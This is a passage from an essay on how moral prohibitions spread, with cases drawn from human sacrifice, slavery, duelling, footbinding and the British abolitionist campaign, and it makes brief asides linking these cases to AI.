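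In 2019 a team reported in *Nature* that moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. The team had used Seshat, a database that describes past societies century by century. In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined how the team had handled gaps in the data. Seshat had labelled 490 of the 801 observations "unknown", and the team had counted all of these as showing no moralising gods. Most came from smaller societies, few of which had writing. In Hawaii, for example, the data dated the first appearance of moralising gods to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote about them. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the result reversed.

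The team retracted the paper in July 2021, according to an update to the original announcement by Keio University (2019), which employed one of the lead researchers. After the data were recoded and the methods changed, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original finding held, with the largest increases in complexity coming before moralizing gods. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) attributes both to warfare, supported by abundant resources.

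Gray and Watts reached a similar conclusion about the order of events with different data. Only 6 of 96 Austronesian cultures had a moralising creator god, and they tended to acquire one after they had become politically complex. Most of the six were in places where Muslim traders had arrived early, so the idea had probably spread through trade. But wider beliefs in supernatural punishment, by ancestral spirits for example, seemed to help complex societies emerge. *Gods are watching and so what?* cautions that all such databases suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. The order of events remains uncertain, and the retraction is a good reason to distrust any confident answer that relies on the absence of records from societies without writing.

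Even a firm answer would leave the end of sacrifice unexplained, because a god who punishes theft may still want victims. Whitehouse, François and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?* In Seshat, fewer than 10 per cent of small-scale societies practised human sacrifice. The share rises to over 80 per cent among complex chiefdoms and early states and falls again among very large ones. They argue that terror could hold a small kingdom together but not an empire of many peoples, so large states had to adopt fairer rules or collapse. On this account, religions spread rules that large states needed anyway. Nor did conversion always make rulers gentler, since societies in the Inland Niger Delta and the Lower Mekong took on more features of older, coercive states after new faiths such as Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism arrived.

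### Whether the change was moral at all

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, argued that the end of witch-burning was not a moral advance, because people stopped executing witches when they stopped believing in them. Nobody, he argued, would call a man humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thought the mice had gone. *The Narrowing Circle* uses the passage to attack the idea that moral concern keeps widening. Modern people no longer think they have the duties to gods that ancient people felt, because they don't believe the gods exist.

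Lewis's argument applies easily to sacrifice. Once a ruler doubted that the dead needed servants, the ordinary rule against murder covered the killing, and he needed no new principle. Liholiho's feast and the Song minister's doubt that any spirit would accept the offering both fit this explanation well.

It fits the Bible less well. The Second Book of Kings tells how the king of Moab, besieged by Israel and its allies, sacrificed his eldest son on the city wall. Great wrath then came upon Israel, and its army withdrew. Scholars disagree about whose wrath it was, but on a plain reading the sacrifice worked. The same book condemns kings of Judah for burning their sons. Its writers apparently thought the act was wrong even when it brought victory, and that view comes close to meeting the test Forsberg's work suggests for a real moral prohibition.

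Jeremiah's denial also blurs Lewis's distinction between fact and morals. Whether God wants children burned sounds like a question of fact, but a worshipper cannot check the answer. Someone who concludes that God could never have asked for this is probably relying on a moral conviction about what a good god would ask. Religions may often change morals this way, by presenting a new judgement as a correction about what the god had always wanted.

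Slavery is a harder case for the religious view, and it largely escapes Lewis's objection. Planters had many false beliefs about the people they enslaved, but they were right that slavery produced sugar and money. A church that condemned slavery therefore had to tell its members to give up a profitable practice.

### The Quakers

The Quakers are a Protestant group founded in England in the 1650s who believe that every person can receive God's light directly, but many early Quakers in America and the Caribbean owned slaves. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their local meeting against slavery, citing the Golden Rule. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to higher meetings, the highest of which declined to rule on it. Fifty years later Pennsylvania's Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay. He had protested against slavery at their yearly meeting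 by running a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed over nearby slaveholders.

In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business and sent John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor, and several others to visit slaveholders in their homes. In 1776 it told local meetings to expel anyone who still refused to free the people they held. Letters and travelling preachers carried the rule across the Atlantic, and London's yearly meeting had already made slave trading a ground for expulsion in 1761.

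Expulsion hurt because a Quaker's marriage, friendships and business credit often depended on the meeting. It worked without a government and applied to rich and poor members alike. This is strong evidence that a religious body can enforce a costly prohibition on its own members. But the prohibition came 88 years after the Germantown petition, even in a small church whose founding belief already supported it. A slaveholder willing to leave the church could also keep his slaves.

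State law could also defeat a church's ban on slaveholding. North Carolina restricted the freeing of slaves, and from 1777 officials there seized and resold people whom Quakers had freed. In 1808 the state's Quaker yearly meeting, which expelled slaveholders, began taking legal ownership of members' slaves so that the enslaved people could live almost as free people.

### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church had far more members than the Quakers, including kings. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine) mainly about AI. In paragraph 176 he writes that the Church had always affirmed human dignity but took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was fully incompatible with it. He calls the delay "a wound in Christian memory" and asks pardon for it in the name of the Church.

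In the paragraph, most of which appears in Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo apologizes for Catholic Church’s legitimizing of slavery*, Leo recalls that even church institutions owned slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages. He adds that the Holy See, the Church's central government, intervened several times at the request of rulers to regulate and legitimise subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". According to Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo apologizes for Vatican’s role in legitimizing slavery*, he thinks those decisions cannot be judged by present standards, but he refuses to play down the delay.

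In the best-known of these decisions, the bull *Dum Diversas* of 1452, Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to conquer Muslims and pagans and enslave them permanently. The Catholic writer Tom Nash points out that 17 years earlier Pope Eugenius IV had ordered the release of enslaved Canary Islanders within 15 days. Many of those islanders had accepted baptism or were preparing for it. The two orders are easier to reconcile if the popes were protecting fellow Christians rather than human beings in general. In 1537 Paul III did forbid the enslavement of Native Americans, converted or not, but Spanish colonists evaded the ban, and no pope issued an equally clear order for Africans.

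*In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* (McLellan, 2026) traces the Church's later record on slavery. Gregory XVI called the slave trade inhuman in 1839, after Britain had freed its slaves. Leo XIII published an encyclical on abolition in 1888, the year Brazil became the last country in the Americas to free its slaves. Between those dates, Catholics could still disagree about what the Church forbade. John England, the bishop of Charleston, assured Americans that Gregory had condemned the slave trade, not slavery as it existed in the southern states. As late as 1866, the Vatican's doctrinal office distinguished moral from immoral forms of slavery.

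Nash defends the Church's record by arguing that the word "slavery" covers several kinds of servitude. In his view, the Church always understood that chattel slavery, in which one person owns another as property, was evil. If so, the Church held that principle for centuries while Catholic planters bought people and still received communion from Catholic priests. Leo's account has much the same difficulty. Belief in human dignity spread wherever the Church did, but the prohibition did not follow until someone ruled that owning people violated that dignity.

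The popes' dealings with kings help to explain the delay. In principle a religion binds rulers as well as subjects, but the popes relied on rulers for protection, money and access to new territories, and Leo says they acted at the request of sovereigns. The Quakers of Philadelphia did not need to please a king, and by 1758 many were withdrawing from Pennsylvania's government. Anna Rowlands, a scholar of Catholic social thought who helped to present the encyclical, told reporters that Leo was treating slavery as a question for the whole Church, not just for individual Christians. John Paul II's apology in 1992 had been for the sins of baptised people.

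Muslim rulers could also find religious grounds for abolition once they wanted it. Islamic law allowed slavery but required masters to treat slaves well. In 1846 Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery there, 35 years before the French invaded. He told religious scholars that masters were not meeting the law's conditions, and the leading jurists agreed. Britain's consul had been pressing him to act for years, so the doctrine probably justified his decision more than it caused it.

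The popes never threatened all slaveholders with expulsion, as the Quakers did, so nobody knows whether Catholic planters would have obeyed. Excommunication did not guarantee obedience. The Council of Trent imposed it on duellists in 1563, but Catholic gentlemen went on duelling for centuries.

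## The case for honour and elite emulation: the end of the duel

Catholic gentlemen kept duelling after 1563 because they feared the contempt of other gentlemen more than excommunication. A duel was a fight by appointment between two men with matching weapons. Each man had a second, usually a friend, who was supposed to try to settle the quarrel first and supervise the fight if that failed. A gentleman who put up with a serious insult or refused a challenge could lose his friends, his clubs and his place in his regiment.

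On the honour view, people give up a practice such as duelling when it stops earning them respect. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah makes this case in *The Honor Code* (2010), which covers duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and the Atlantic slave trade. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he argues that people widely agreed all three were wrong long before any movement ended them. Harvey (2011), in *Analysing honour*, quotes the thesis in its strongest form: "Practices are eradicated only when they come into conflict with honour." Elite emulation can then spread the change, because people who took up a practice to resemble their social superiors have a reason to drop it when their superiors do.

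### Bans that failed

The Council of Trent's *Decree on Reformation* blamed duelling on the devil and excommunicated the fighters, their seconds, their advisers and anyone who watched. Fighters were to lose all their property, and those who died could not have a church burial. A ruler who allowed a duel in a town he held from the Church would lose the town. The decree also sentenced duellists to "perpetual infamy", but bishops could not make gentlemen think less of each other for fighting.

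The French crown could enforce its laws by force, but it did little better at stopping duels. Henry IV made duelling a capital crime in 1602 but freely pardoned nobles who broke the law. In 1627 Louis XIII had the count of Bouteville beheaded for fighting in a Paris square in broad daylight, and Louis XIV issued another severe edict in 1679. French nobles were still duelling when the Revolution began. The Regimental Rogue's *Duelling in the Army* points out that in Britain, where duelling was also illegal, the magistrates and army officers who should have stopped it came from the class that felt bound by the honour code.

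Meanwhile, duelling spread by imitation. American colonists fought few duels before the eighteenth century, partly because Puritan and Quaker settlers had no interest in aristocratic swordplay. According to *Duels of Honor* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2014), colonists took up duelling as they began to copy European aristocrats, and duels became more frequent after about 1760.

### Two British duels

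In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea to a duel for publicly accusing him of dishonesty. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air. If Wellington had killed Winchilsea, he would have been tried in the House of Lords, and his government would probably have fallen. He took the risk because, as he wrote in his challenge, satisfaction was something "which a Gentleman never refuses to give".

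On 1 July 1843 Lieutenant Munro fatally shot his brother-in-law, Lieutenant Colonel Fawcett, in a duel in north London after a family quarrel. Munro fled abroad. Hansard's *Supply Duelling*, part of the official record of debates in Parliament, includes a letter in which he defended himself. He wrote that he had spent the day before the duel seeking advice, and that all six men who gave him an opinion, most of them officers, told him he had to fight unless Fawcett apologised. One, a general, said that no officer "could possibly exist under such an insult". That night Munro signed a paper saying that he deeply deplored the duel and was being forced into it.

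Munro had an obvious motive to say so, but several members of Parliament described the same pressure. Captain Bernal admitted that he had helped drive an officer out of his regiment for refusing to fight. He also described an ensign who had recently lost his rank and pay for six months because he took a blow without seeking redress. Thomas Duncombe, who read Munro's letter to the House, said that everyone there seemed to condemn duelling, but that hardly any of them would have acted differently after such an insult.

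### Why men fought when they wanted duelling to end

An invented example shows how a whole group can get stuck like this. Suppose that fighting a duel does a gentleman 7 units of harm, counting the risks of death, injury and prosecution. Refusing does him 10*p* units of harm, where *p* is the share of his peers who still honour the code and will shun him. He therefore refuses only if *p* is below 0.7. When all his peers honour the code, refusing would do him 10 units of harm, so he fights. Everyone else reasons the same way, so each man who quarrels suffers 7 units of harm, although they would all prefer a world without duels.

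If *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.65, the penalty for refusing drops from 7.5 to 6.5, and every man refuses. Someone counting duels would think they had seen a moral revolution, although only one man in ten had changed his mind. The change would tend to last, since people find it hard to keep shunning men for something everybody does.

Real people differ in how much they mind fighting. Suppose ten officers all honour the code at first, and any officer who refuses a duel also stops shunning others who refuse. On a points scale, each officer minds refusing by 10 when all ten honour the code, and by one point less after each refusal. The first officer is devout and minds fighting by 11, so he refuses. The second minds fighting by 9.5 and now minds refusing by only 9, so he refuses too. The third then refuses because he minds fighting by 8.5 and refusing by 8. If the officers' objections to fighting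 continue downwards in steps of one, all ten end up refusing. But if the second officer minded fighting by 8.5 instead of 9.5, he would fight, and so would the other eight. Duelling can therefore disappear in one group and look as secure as ever in another with almost identical opinions.

*p* also has to be measured within the group whose respect a man needs. By 1843 much of the British public disapproved of duelling, but Munro asked army men, and among them *p* looked close to 1. Outside opinion may have just as little influence on any close-knit group, including AI researchers.

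### What changed in Britain

The government responded to Fawcett's death by refusing his widow a pension and removing Munro from the army. The Spectator's *A Law Impossible to Obey* mocked both measures, and the public for discovering only after a disaster that duelling was wrong. In March 1844 Sir Henry Hardinge, the minister responsible for army administration, announced new Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. His role was awkward because he had been Wellington's second in a duel in 1829.

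Under the new articles an officer could lose his commission for sending or accepting a challenge, for failing to stop a duel he knew about, or for reproaching an officer who refused a challenge. Officers who could not settle a quarrel were to take it to their commander. The full text, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces from 1854, also includes praise for officers who apologise and a declaration that refusing a challenge brings no disgrace.

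Much of this was old. Hansard records that a few days earlier Hardinge had read out existing articles that threatened challengers with dismissal and declared that there was no disgrace in refusing a challenge. The duty to take a quarrel to the commander gave officers a respectable way to avoid fighting, and Munro's removal suggested that the army might now enforce its rules. But Hardinge also told the House that there was now one duel where there had once been fifty, and that the seventy or eighty officers at Chatham had not fought one for eight years. He was defending the army, so he may have exaggerated the decline. If his figures are even roughly right, most of the decline came before the new articles.

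The last fatal duel between Englishmen was fought near Gosport in 1845. The last recorded in England was fought in Surrey in 1852, when one Frenchman killed another, and three of the seconds went to prison for two months. The honour code survived after fatal duels ended. *Cut…paste…fire! Victorian journalism, duelling and the fabrication of history* argues that newspapers treated each notorious case as the end of duelling, and that Britons went on proposing duels into the late Victorian period. In the 1860s an army captain complained that his colonel had tried to bully him out of the regiment for not fighting a duel.

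### Vulgarity and ridicule

Appiah attributes the decline of duelling to social class. In the early nineteenth century merchants, lawyers and doctors took up duelling to show that they were gentlemen, and aristocrats found that it no longer set them apart. Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* reports his argument that the spread of duelling to common men changed the honour attached to it. A cheap popular press also let people outside the gentry mock the practice, as cartoonists mocked Wellington. Appiah concludes that "ridicule at last did more than morality to kill dueling".

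The historian David Brion Davis, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, agrees that changes in class were essential but does not accept that moral argument was irrelevant. He thinks the old objections to duelling gained new force once the public had more influence. Davis also complains that Appiah never explains where the new idea of honour came from. This is a serious gap. If people stopped respecting duellists partly because they had come to think killing over an insult was wrong, then the moral argument worked by reducing respect for duellists, and the two explanations are compatible.

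### Duelling as a test of trustworthiness

In *The Duel of Honor*, the economists Allen and Reed (2006) explain the duel without appealing to a change in moral opinion. They argue that it tested how much a man had invested in his relationships with other members of the ruling class, which aristocrats could not observe directly. Politics depended on favours and promises that no court would enforce, so a man with valuable connections to lose was safer to deal with.

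To reuse the numbers from the earlier example, suppose a well-connected man would lose 10 if his peers shut him out, while a newcomer with few connections would lose only 3. If fighting a duel means a loss of 7, the first man fights and the second refuses, so everyone learns who has more to lose. If it meant a loss of only 2, both would fight and nobody could tell them apart. Allen and Reed can therefore explain why men fought over trifles, since the quarrel was only an occasion for the test, and why the rules were strict and some people could not take part. On their account, the duel became pointless once governments had better ways to secure honest service than personal trust.

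The timing fits Britain only loosely. The government opened most civil service posts to competitive examination in 1870 and stopped selling army commissions in 1871, years after duelling had nearly died out. Prussia fits the theory even less well, because it had required its officials to pass examinations since the eighteenth century, yet its gentlemen still duelled in 1914.

The British army does provide some evidence that institutions replaced the duel. An army order of 1854, also in Dickens Journals Online, explains that commanders had tolerated duels because they kept officers polite. It warns that behaviour which once justified a challenge would now lead to the offender's removal. But here the army was taking over the punishment of bad manners, which is different from testing whether a man could be trusted with public money.

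### France, Germany and the American South

In France men fought up to 500 duels a year until 1914, according to an estimate in Historia. Georges Clemenceau, a journalist and future prime minister, may have fought 22. Duelling there had spread well beyond the aristocracy, and a Berlin newspaper joked in 1901 that French duels were perfectly safe. On Appiah's account, this spread and ridicule should have ended the practice. In the earlier example, though, safety would help to preserve it. If the danger of fighting counts for only 1, a man will refuse only when fewer than a tenth of his peers still honour the code. The French duel is also hard to reconcile with Allen and Reed's view of duelling as a test, since a test that almost anyone would take cannot reveal much about the men who take it.

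German duels were more often fatal, and German officers had more to lose by refusing. Emperor Wilhelm I declared in 1874 that he would not tolerate an officer who did not know how to defend his honour, and an officer who declined a challenge risked his commission. Middle-class Germans badly wanted commissions in the army reserve, which brought them under the same code. So elite emulation, which Appiah thinks discredited the duel in Britain, helped keep it going in Germany.

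In the American South, a gentleman could "post" a man who would neither fight nor apologise, by putting up a notice about his conduct where others of their class would see it. A note to Project Gutenberg's *The Code of Honor* calls this the ultimate sanction. John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina who wrote the code in 1838, thought denouncing duelling was a waste of time where public opinion "enjoins resistance". Southern honour was also tied to slavery, since white men claimed a standing that they denied to the people they enslaved. The Civil War destroyed slavery and ruined much of the planter class, and duels became rare within about twenty years.

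Campaigners in continental Europe tried to change opinion by winning over elites first. In 1900 the Austrian army stripped an officer of his commission for refusing a duel on religious grounds, and Alfonso de Borbón, a Spanish prince, began organising anti-duelling leagues in response. The leagues recruited nobles, officers and professors who would reject the duel publicly. They also asked for heavier penalties for insults and promoted courts of honour, where respected men could settle a quarrel without a fight. This was a sensible way to make refusing easier, because the members were people whose contempt a gentleman feared. But Frenchmen and Germans were still fighting duels when war broke out in 1914.

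The First World War largely ended duelling, which the anti-duelling leagues had failed to do. Defeat brought down the German and Austrian monarchies and broke up the officer corps that had enforced the code. France won and kept its republic, yet duels became rare there too. A common explanation is that men who had survived the trenches did not need a duel to prove their courage, and that the ritual looked absurd after 1.4 million French deaths. This is plausible but hard to test. A few Frenchmen kept duelling, and two politicians fought with swords near Paris as late as 1967.

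The duel is therefore better evidence of how a prohibition can take hold within a country than of how it crosses borders. Britain was the richest and most powerful state in Europe when its gentlemen stopped duelling. French and German gentlemen admired much about their British counterparts but kept duelling for another sixty years.

### Footbinding and the marriage pledge

In China, by contrast, foreign opinion seems to have mattered a great deal. For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, bending the smaller toes under and forcing the sole towards the heel until the foot was only a few inches long. The girls were in severe pain for years and often had trouble walking for life. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, traces the custom from dancers at the imperial court to the upper classes and then to most of the population. The custom kept its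 prestige as it spread through elite emulation, and families of higher rank aimed for smaller feet.

Bans had no lasting effect on footbinding either. The Manchu emperors, whose own people did not bind feet, outlawed it in 1665 and issued another edict in 1847. Mackie, a political scientist, explains this by treating footbinding as a convention, which each family follows because the others do. Parents believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so even those who hated binding did it. He compares them to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting down, but anyone who sits alone can't see the stage.

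In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The idea came from the American temperance pledge. The second promise meant that girls with unbound feet would have potential husbands. Such a society needs only enough families for their children to marry one another, which is far fewer than a majority, and each new member gives the others a better choice of partners. Mackie adds that campaigners who publicised the harm of binding made families readier to stop, which reduced the number who had to stop before the rest of the marriage market followed. A Chinese anti-footbinding society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

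Footbinding ended quickly once it began to decline. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must compare generations of girls, since grown women's feet did not recover. A convention should collapse this quickly, and Mackie argues that the general modernisation of Chinese family life came too late and too gradually to explain the decline.

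Mackie proposed that the same pledge could end female genital cutting in Africa. In a later chapter, he reports that villagers in Senegal had devised their own pledge without knowing about his article. Their success supports the method, but later surveys in Sudan raised doubts about the theory. Families that cut their daughters were living in the same communities as families that did not, which should be unusual if families must follow the local majority to find husbands for their daughters.

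### Shame before foreigners

After Japan defeated China in 1895, many Chinese officials concluded that their country had to learn from foreigners to survive. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei urged the emperor to ban footbinding, writing, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." He also claimed that mothers with natural feet gave Europe and America stronger children. Reformers pointed out that nobody had bound feet in the time of Confucius, which let patriots oppose the custom without seeming to copy foreigners.

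Appiah treats China's rejection of footbinding as a case of national honour, in which people feel ashamed of what their country does. Davis replies that Kang's points about weak children and competition between nations were new arguments, so the Chinese case does not show that arguments were irrelevant. The shame also depended on force, since European and Japanese opinion mattered in Beijing partly because their armies had beaten China's. French duellists had no comparable reason to care what the British thought, and the same difference in standing may affect norm cascades among states.

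The anthropologist Hill Gates explains the decline of footbinding without appealing to honour or pledges. She surveyed women in rural China and found that almost none remembered hearing any campaign against it. Binding had been most common where girls did seated work at home, such as spinning and weaving, and she argues that it declined as cheap factory cloth made that work worthless. Later research suggests that parents overestimated how much bound feet helped a daughter to marry well. If so, families could have stopped alone with less harm to their daughters' marriage prospects than Mackie's account implies.

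Mackie answers that Gates's findings complement his own, because villagers who never met a campaigner could still have followed the example of richer families. Gates's explanation is strong for the villages, where most Chinese people lived, but weaker for wealthy families in the large cities, who did not depend on their daughters' spinning and were among the first to stop footbinding. These families were also the most likely to read Kang, meet foreigners and join a society.

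## The case for moral entrepreneurs: campaigns and cascades

A family in Shanghai could join an anti-footbinding society only because someone had founded one, written its pledge and sought members. Those who credit moral entrepreneurs with spreading prohibitions think this organising matters more than public opinion. On this view, people may dislike a practice for generations, but it will survive until a few of them organise. The organisers must then win over enough governments, or the right ones, for the rest to follow. The best evidence is the British campaign against the slave trade, which began with a committee of twelve men in 1787 and led to an Act of Parliament twenty years later.

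### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

While a norm is emerging, moral entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt it. Most act out of empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, since few gain anything if they succeed. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found the Red Cross. He had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and sometimes they have to break social rules. British suffragettes broke windows and went on hunger strike because the accepted ways of doing politics excluded them.

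In a cascade, governments that have adopted the norm press others to do the same, using praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions or aid. International organisations and campaigners join in. A government may now adopt the norm without a campaign at home, because it wants to look legitimate to its own citizens and to other states, or because its leaders want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are insecure about their standing to be the most eager, which fits the Chinese reformers who turned against footbinding after China's defeat in 1895.

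People internalise a norm through habit, law and professional training. Army doctors and lawyers learn certain rules as students and carry them into government service. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm, as they have stopped arguing about whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of countries have adopted the norm. Twenty countries, roughly a third of the total, had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines reached 60 countries, again about a third, in May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty banning them that December.

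Two cases are weak evidence for a general threshold, especially since scholars identified both thresholds only afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can yet explain why tipping happens or predict when it will. The suffrage cascade also had several causes. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945 under American occupation, and Indian women gained equal voting rights in the constitution of a newly independent state, which had to write its own electoral rules anyway.

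Which states adopt a norm also matters more than how many do. Denmark banned its slave trade from 1803, but Danish ships carried only a small share of the captives who crossed the Atlantic. British ships had carried more captives in the eighteenth century than any other country's, so Britain, unlike Denmark, was a critical state. A state can also be critical because others respect it. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments by supporting the land-mine treaty. But a norm can cascade without every critical state, since the land-mine ban spread even though the United States refused to sign.

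### Why disapproval became a movement

Many educated people in Britain disapproved of slavery well before a national campaign began in 1787. Montesquieu had attacked it in 1748, playwrights had put sympathetic African characters on the London stage, and in 1772 a judge had ruled that a master could not ship a man named James Somerset out of England against his will. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown tries to explain the delay in *Moral Capital* (2006).

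In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, Brown compares slavery to eating meat. Many people who buy meat know that it involves cruelty, but they buy it because everyone does. Brown thinks people rarely act on such knowledge, so explaining why people disapproved of slavery doesn't explain why some of them did something about it. Similarly, polls in which people say they fear superintelligence don't show that they will act on that fear.

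Brown's answer is the American Revolution. American patriots accused Britain of tyranny while many of them owned slaves, and British writers pointed this out. The Americans replied that British merchants had brought the slaves. Each side was trying to embarrass the other, which made sense only if both already thought slavery was shameful. The quarrel made a political issue of something everyone had found convenient to ignore. After losing the war, Britons who worried about their nation's character could restore some of its moral standing by opposing the slave trade. Brown adds that London could hardly have interfered with slavery before the war, since the colonists had resisted even a tax on tea.

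Brown also doubts that the campaigners were as selfless as Finnemore and Sikkink's account might suggest. Thomas Clarkson, who did more of the work than anyone, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks every abolitionist but one had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, such as reviving religion or defending the empire. This helped the movement, because people who agreed on little else could all use it for their own purposes.

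*The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) gives more weight to people and organisations. Campaigners for parliamentary reform had already built a national network of correspondents, and many of them needed a new cause after reform failed. Black writers in London made it harder to deny the humanity of enslaved people. In 1783 one of them, Olaudah Equiano, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard and whose owners then claimed on the insurance. These explanations fit with Brown's, since a political opening achieves little without people ready to use it. But Britain is only one case, and we can't observe what would have happened there in the 1780s without the war.

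### Evidence, petitions and a picture

Nine of the twelve founders of the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade were Quakers, whose church had already forbidden slave trading. Each committee member first wrote to a dozen friends, and by July 1787 the society had a list of about 130 correspondents around the country. Clarkson estimated that nine in ten of them were Quakers.

The committee decided to attack the trade and leave slavery itself alone. Many members expected that planters who could no longer buy new captives would have to treat those they already held better, and that slavery would then decline. A ban on the trade was also easier to ask of Parliament, because it did not take away anyone's existing property.

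Clarkson toured the slaving ports to collect evidence. He obtained ships' muster rolls, which showed how many sailors had died, and used them against the claim that the trade was a good training ground for the navy. In Bristol he met Alexander Falconbridge, a former slave-ship surgeon, who later testified to the government's inquiry. Clarkson drew up a list of 145 questions so that supporters elsewhere could interview witnesses.

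In December 1787 campaigners in Manchester held a public meeting and organised a petition against the slave trade, which London journalists had expected the manufacturing north to defend. They spent almost £130 on printing their resolutions in newspapers across Britain and Ireland, and wrote to the mayor of every large town asking for similar petitions. Parliament received more than a hundred petitions against the trade in 1788. Historians disagree about whether Manchester or London led this effort, but Jones shows that Manchester's campaigners used the press because they had fewer private contacts, and that London then copied this method.

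Parliament responded in 1788 by regulating the slave trade. Sir William Dolben, an MP horrified by a visit to an empty slave ship, introduced a bill to limit how many captives a ship could carry per ton. It became law that July. Several abolitionists disliked it because they feared it would imply that the trade was acceptable if conducted properly. James Ramsay, a clergyman who had lived in the Caribbean, wrote, "Regulate murder as you please, it still remains murder." A Liverpool supporter worried that the bill would weaken public enthusiasm.

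The campaigners used the new rules against the trade in their most famous picture, which showed how crowded a slave ship could legally be. In December 1788 the Plymouth committee printed 1,500 copies of a plan of a slave ship's lower deck. The London committee redrew it in 1789 with the measurements of a real Liverpool ship, the *Brookes*, and sent it to every member of both Houses. UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates* credits the plan to Clarkson, though the idea came from Plymouth. The London version showed 454 people lying in rows, the number Dolben's Act allowed the *Brookes* to carry, with sixteen inches of width for each man.

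### Sugar and signatures

The Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, began an inquiry into the slave trade in February 1788. In May 1789 the Commons insisted on hearing its own evidence, and in April 1791 it rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. A few months later William Fox, a Baptist writer, published a pamphlet urging people to stop buying West Indian sugar. He told readers that for every pound of sugar they ate, they consumed two ounces of human flesh. One printer alone had produced 70,000 copies by the end of the year.

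Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. The figure may be too high, because he was a campaigner and sugar was expensive at the time. The boycott ended too soon to hurt the planters much, but Jones argues that it mattered as a way to recruit people. Women could not sign the petitions, but they bought the household's sugar, and some families stopped eating it because their children insisted. Servants and artisans could take part too. Clarkson had noticed that the boycott pamphlet won over people who had no time to read the parliamentary evidence, and he asked his correspondents to circulate it before the next round of petitions.

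In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. The usual estimate is about 390,000 or 400,000 signatures. The historian Seymour Drescher based it on only 44 petitions, and Jones thinks it may be a little high. If it is roughly right, something like one adult man in seven signed. The share of petitions open to all of a town's inhabitants rose from about half in 1788 to more than four-fifths in 1792. Defenders of the trade also sent petitions, as UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes, but never on this scale.

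The Commons voted that April to end the trade gradually, by 1796, but the Lords put off the question, and the campaign then collapsed. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had risen in August 1791, France executed its king in January 1793, and Britain went to war with France the following month. Defenders of the slave trade could now present any popular movement for liberty as the start of a revolution. The London committee stopped meeting in 1797.

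### The Act of 1807

When the committee met again in 1804, it worked quietly. Its leaders called off a public meeting in 1805. The next year they asked supporters to write separately to their members of Parliament and to avoid any sign that someone had prompted them. In 1806 Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which supporters could defend as a way to weaken Britain's wartime rivals. The bill passed its last Commons vote by 35 to 13, with most members absent. The general ban on the slave trade passed its main Commons vote by 283 to 16 in 1807 and received royal assent on 25 March.

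Drescher believes public opinion still mattered at the end, since some candidates in the 1806 election promised to vote for abolition. Jones finds less evidence of this and points out that the committee was trying to make a small organised effort look spontaneous. The mass campaign peaked fifteen years before the law passed, so the petitions can't have directly forced Parliament to act. But they probably made the trade hard to defend in public, which left its supporters relying on delay. Once the war and a sympathetic government gave abolitionists an opening, few members wanted to speak against abolition.

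Seven years later, the peace treaty of 1814 allowed France to resume its slave trade for five years. Campaigners protested with 861 petitions carrying about 755,000 signatures, which showed how far public opinion had moved. British planters did not oppose the petitions, because they did not want French rivals to buy slaves when they themselves could not.

### How campaigns cross borders

The British campaigners tried to persuade foreigners directly. Clarkson spent months in Paris in 1789, and an ally, Zachary Macaulay, went there in 1814 to stir up French opinion. Neither had much success. France had an abolitionist society, but it was a small club of well-connected men, with nothing like the Quaker network behind it. A campaign method may therefore fail to spread to a country that lacks people to carry it out.

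Sikkink and another political scientist, Margaret Keck, describe a different route, which they call the boomerang pattern, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). Campaigners whose own government will not listen send information to allies abroad. Those allies lobby their own governments and international organisations, which put pressure on the government that ignored the campaigners.

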